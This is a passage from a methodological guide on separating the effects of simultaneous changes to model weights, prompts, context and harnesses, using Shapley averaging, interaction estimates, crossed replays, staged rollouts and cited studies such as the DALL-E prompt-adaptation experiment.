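
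A common compromise is to average over the possible orders:

- weights: (6 + 16) / 2 = 11 points
- context: (8 − 2) / 2 = 3 points

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a change in a model's performance among several simultaneous changes in the data.

The average is a fair way to split the credit, but it doesn't describe what either change does alone. The two changes separately add 6 and −2 points, or 4 in total, yet together they add 14. The difference is the interaction:

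74 − 66 − 58 + 60 = 10 points

An interaction means that the effect of one change depends on the other. The average doesn't remove it, but gives half to each part: 6 + 5 = 11 for the weights and −2 + 5 = 3 for the context. A second product could have the same averages and no interaction at all:

| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, old context | 60% | 60% |
| New weights, old context | 66% | 71% |
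| Old weights, new context | 58% | 63% |
| New weights, new context | 74% | 74% |

In the second product, the new context adds 3 points with either set of weights. In the first, it subtracts 2 points with the old weights and adds 8 with the new ones. If the provider withdrew the new weights, the second developer could keep the new context and get 63%, but the first developer would do better to restore the old context too.

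Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If each combination gets its own 1,000 independent requests, the standard error of the interaction is

SE = √( Σ p(1 − p) / 1,000 ) ≈ 3 points

where p is the success rate of each combination. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 4 to 16 points. The standard error of each average effect is half as large, about 1.5 points, which gives 8 to 14 points for the weights and roughly 0 to 6 for the context. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take 4,000 requests per combination. Using the same requests for all four usually reduces these errors.

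Claude Code's length limit seems to have interacted little with the weights, since the drop was the same for both Opus models. In other cases, one factor reverses the effect of another. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) varied the prompt language and the answer language independently. English answers were 224 words longer than Norwegian ones when the prompt was in English, but 76 words shorter when it was in Norwegian. On average, English answers were 74 words longer, which isn't close to either result.

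### More than two changes

If the developer separates the prompt from retrieval, there are three parts, eight combinations and six possible orders. Five parts give 32 combinations and 120 orders. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of small language models by running a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 combinations, each twice.

Running fewer combinations makes some effects indistinguishable, a problem known as aliasing. Suppose a developer has changed three parts but runs only four of the eight combinations: new weights alone, a new prompt alone, new retrieval alone, and all three together. The new weights make no difference, but the new prompt and new retrieval together add 10 points. The first three combinations score 60% and the last scores 70%. The two combinations with new weights average 65% and the other two average 60%, so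 the new weights seem to add 5 points. To discover the mistake, the developer needs to run at least one more combination, such as the new prompt and retrieval with the old weights.

*Knowing the Store* (2026) describes an agent whose score improved after researchers added information to its memory index and made two changes to its prompt at the same time. When they tested the changes separately, the new index raised the score by 0.198 (interval 0.130 to 0.264). The prompt changes had effects of 0.013 and −0.019, neither distinguishable from zero. The index therefore explains most of the improvement, at least under the conditions they varied.

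An average over all requests can also hide a large effect on one type of request. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold (harness) had little effect on safety scores overall, but changed one DeepSeek model's score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points. Breaking down the crossed replay results by type of request would reveal such an effect.

### Users who rewrote their prompts

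People also change their prompts when they get a new model, which can make the model look better than it would with the old prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this effect in image generators with a crossed replay (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2024). In December 2023, they asked people online to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. They randomly gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without telling the user. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts and could earn a bonus for a close match. The final sample included 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

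People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, by 0.0164 on the researchers' similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers then ran the prompts from each group on both models, without the automatic rewriting:

| Change in similarity | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Baseline | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

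Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the gain to the model and about 48% to the new prompts. The two shares don't quite add up to 100% because the researchers estimated them separately.

This split counts the model's effect first. Counting the prompts first gives them 12% of the credit and the model 88%. Averaging the two orders gives the prompts about 30% and the model about 70%. The claim that half of the gain came from users is therefore correct for people who already have DALL-E 3 and are deciding whether to rewrite their old prompts, but not for people who still have DALL-E 2, where the new prompts hardly helped.

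The interaction, about 0.006, is uncertain. The new prompts had a statistically significant effect on DALL-E 3 but not on DALL-E 2, which isn't enough to show that the two effects differ. If the estimates were independent, their p-values would imply a standard error of about 0.005 for the difference. The true standard error is probably smaller because both estimates use the same prompts.

The researchers ran the replay months after the experiment, so they also repeated the original combinations in case the models had changed. OpenAI had updated its content filters in the meantime, and 371 of 18,990 prompts produced fewer images than before or none.

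The automatic rewriting reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%, partly because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target picture. An outsider who compared only the two products could have greatly underestimated how much the new model had improved.

These 2024 results come from one upgrade and one kind of task. In the journal version of the study, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) added an experiment from summer 2025 in which 1,857 people designed logos with the same models. The model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the prompts for 7.2%, a share that wasn't distinguishable from zero. The order hardly matters here, because the new prompts made almost no difference on DALL-E 2 either. A language model judged the logos, and human raters often disagreed about them, so small gains from better prompts may have been hard to detect.

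### Later tests with language models

Tests with language models also show that the value of a prompt depends on the weights, but there is no standard share of a shift to assign to the prompt or the weights. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested five ways of prompting on 218 programming tasks, using older and newer models from three families. Structured prompts, such as those with worked examples, helped the newer GPT model less than the older one, and sometimes made its results worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially. A developer who moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and kept an elaborate prompt might therefore have underestimated the new model.

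Moving a prompt between unrelated models has mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts on models they hadn't been optimised for. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) did this with 11 models on a reasoning test, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

The effect of a harness can also depend on the model. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Every model ran from a fixed copy of its weights on the researchers' own computers, which rules out hidden updates by a provider. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best for every model and task. But these were five different models,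 so the result doesn't show how much a harness matters when a company replaces one snapshot with the next.

Small tests can make such interactions look more certain than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with each of four scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task with three of the scaffolds and by three tasks with the fourth. Each combination of model and scaffold had only one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the larger lead with the fourth scaffold could easily be luck.

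*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts behind Tursio, a business search tool, passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1. After the company rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed them all. Comparing only the old and new products would have shown no change, although the new weights had lowered the pass rate by two percentage points and the new prompts had restored it. Comparing the two models on the old prompts favours GPT-4-32k, because the company had adjusted those prompts until that model passed every test.

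Casey and colleagues, by contrast, found that their prompt for Claude 3 Haiku worked well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and that none of the rewritten versions was clearly better. One automatically optimised prompt raised the estimated share of correct answers by 8 percentage points on the company's own questions, but made no clear difference on a public test. It also made the model decline to answer more often.

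### When the old parts are gone

A full crossed replay needs the old weights, and providers eventually withdraw them. For example, OpenAI scheduled GPT-4-32k to shut down on 6 June 2025, after which Tursio could no longer expect to test new prompts on it. Other evidence can partly substitute for the replay, but each kind depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

Archived answers can replace a new run of the old weights with the old context. In the worked example, the developer would have the 60% score from the archive and could still measure the 66% and 74% scores with the new weights. Only the score for the old weights with the new context would be missing. If the developer thinks that score would have been between 55% and 70%, the average credit for the weights is between 5 and 12.5 points. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting a single figure based on one order.

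The archive is a fair substitute only if nothing else has changed since, including the settings and the grading. The developer can check this by taking another model that is still available and repeating some of its archived requests. If its new answers differ from the saved ones by more than chance, the archive isn't comparable. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can help with this check by finding patterns of words that differ systematically between two sets of answers and separating them from random variation.

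The prompts can also differ slightly when one of the models being compared has been withdrawn. A provider withdrew a Llama model before the main experiment in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), so the researchers had only its answers to an earlier version of their prompts. That version had formatting errors and didn't mention that the chance of winning was 50%. The researchers reported those results as preliminary because a difference from the other models could have come from the wording.

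**A staged rollout** lets a company compare users who have switched with those who haven't. Suppose success rises from 70% to 76% among people who get the new version, and from 68% to 70% among the others over the same weeks. The estimated effect is

(76 − 70) − (70 − 68) = 4 points

Subtracting the second group's change removes anything that affected everyone, such as an easier mix of requests. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the switch. That assumption is doubtful if the gap between them was already growing in earlier weeks. It can easily fail when enthusiastic users volunteer for early access, so random assignment is better. The rollout can also affect people who haven't switched, for instance if the new version shares a memory store with the old one. A sudden change in their results on the day of the rollout would be a warning sign.

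If the new weights and the new prompt are always released together, a rollout measures only their combined effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes the same problem in agent benchmarks. If a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, its general effect can't be distinguished from its effect on that benchmark. Some overlap is enough to separate the effects. For example, a company could randomly give the new prompt to half of the users on each set of weights, so that live traffic includes all four combinations of weights and prompt.

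**The timing of a break** can connect a change in behaviour to a changelog entry if the changelog is complete and nothing else happened at about the same time. Coincidences are more likely than they seem. If a changelog has ten entries in 90 days and the investigator accepts any entry within two days of the break, these windows can cover 50 of the 90 days, so a break on a random day would match an entry 56% of the time. With hourly monitoring and entries accepted only within one hour of the break, this falls to about 1%.

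An explanation is doubtful if the behaviour shifted before the supposed cause, or if some users with the same version saw no shift. If the provider undoes the suspected change and the old behaviour returns within the hour, coincidence is much less likely.

If the old model was open-weight, a saved copy is the best replacement, because anyone who has the file can still run the missing combinations. The copy must use the old template, numerical format and sampling settings. If it can't reproduce archived answers from the old host, apart from random variation, one of these is probably different.

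For a closed model, a different open-weight model can serve as a control. The developer keeps the control's weights and settings fixed and gives it the same requests and retrieved documents. If both models improve by about the same amount after the index changes, the documents are a likely cause. If only the closed model improves, a change in its weights is more likely. This assumes that both models respond to a new context in the same way, which is often false. In the worked example, the new context lowered the score by 2 points with a model's old weights and raised it by 8 points with the same model's new weights. The developer can test the assumption on earlier changes that affected only the context. If the two models' scores changed by different amounts then, the control isn't reliable.

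### From an observed pattern to the next test

More than one row of this table can apply at once. If two do, the best next step is a crossed replay of the suspected parts.

| Observed pattern | Likeliest cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers get a different score when graded again | Grading | Use one grader for both periods |
| Live success falls, but results on fixed questions don't | Mix of users or requests | Compare requests of the same type |
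| Today, the old request still gives the old behaviour and the new request doesn't | Prompt, settings or retrieved text | Restore one difference at a time |
| The change appears only with search on | Retrieval | Give the current model the old passages |
| The change affects one account and disappears with memory off | Stored memory | Restore an older copy of the notes |
| The change depends on the platform, region or hour | Serving stack | Try the same snapshot elsewhere |
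| Old requests give new behaviour everywhere, with caches bypassed | New weights or hidden instructions | Compare with a fixed snapshot; check the output subspace if possible |
| A new snapshot knows things that only the product's users had typed | Learning from deployment | Train a comparison copy without their data |
| The overall score is steady, but many answers have changed | Two changes that cancel out | Run a crossed replay |
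| A new prompt helps one snapshot and harms another | Interaction between prompt and weights | Test the exact pair that will go into use |
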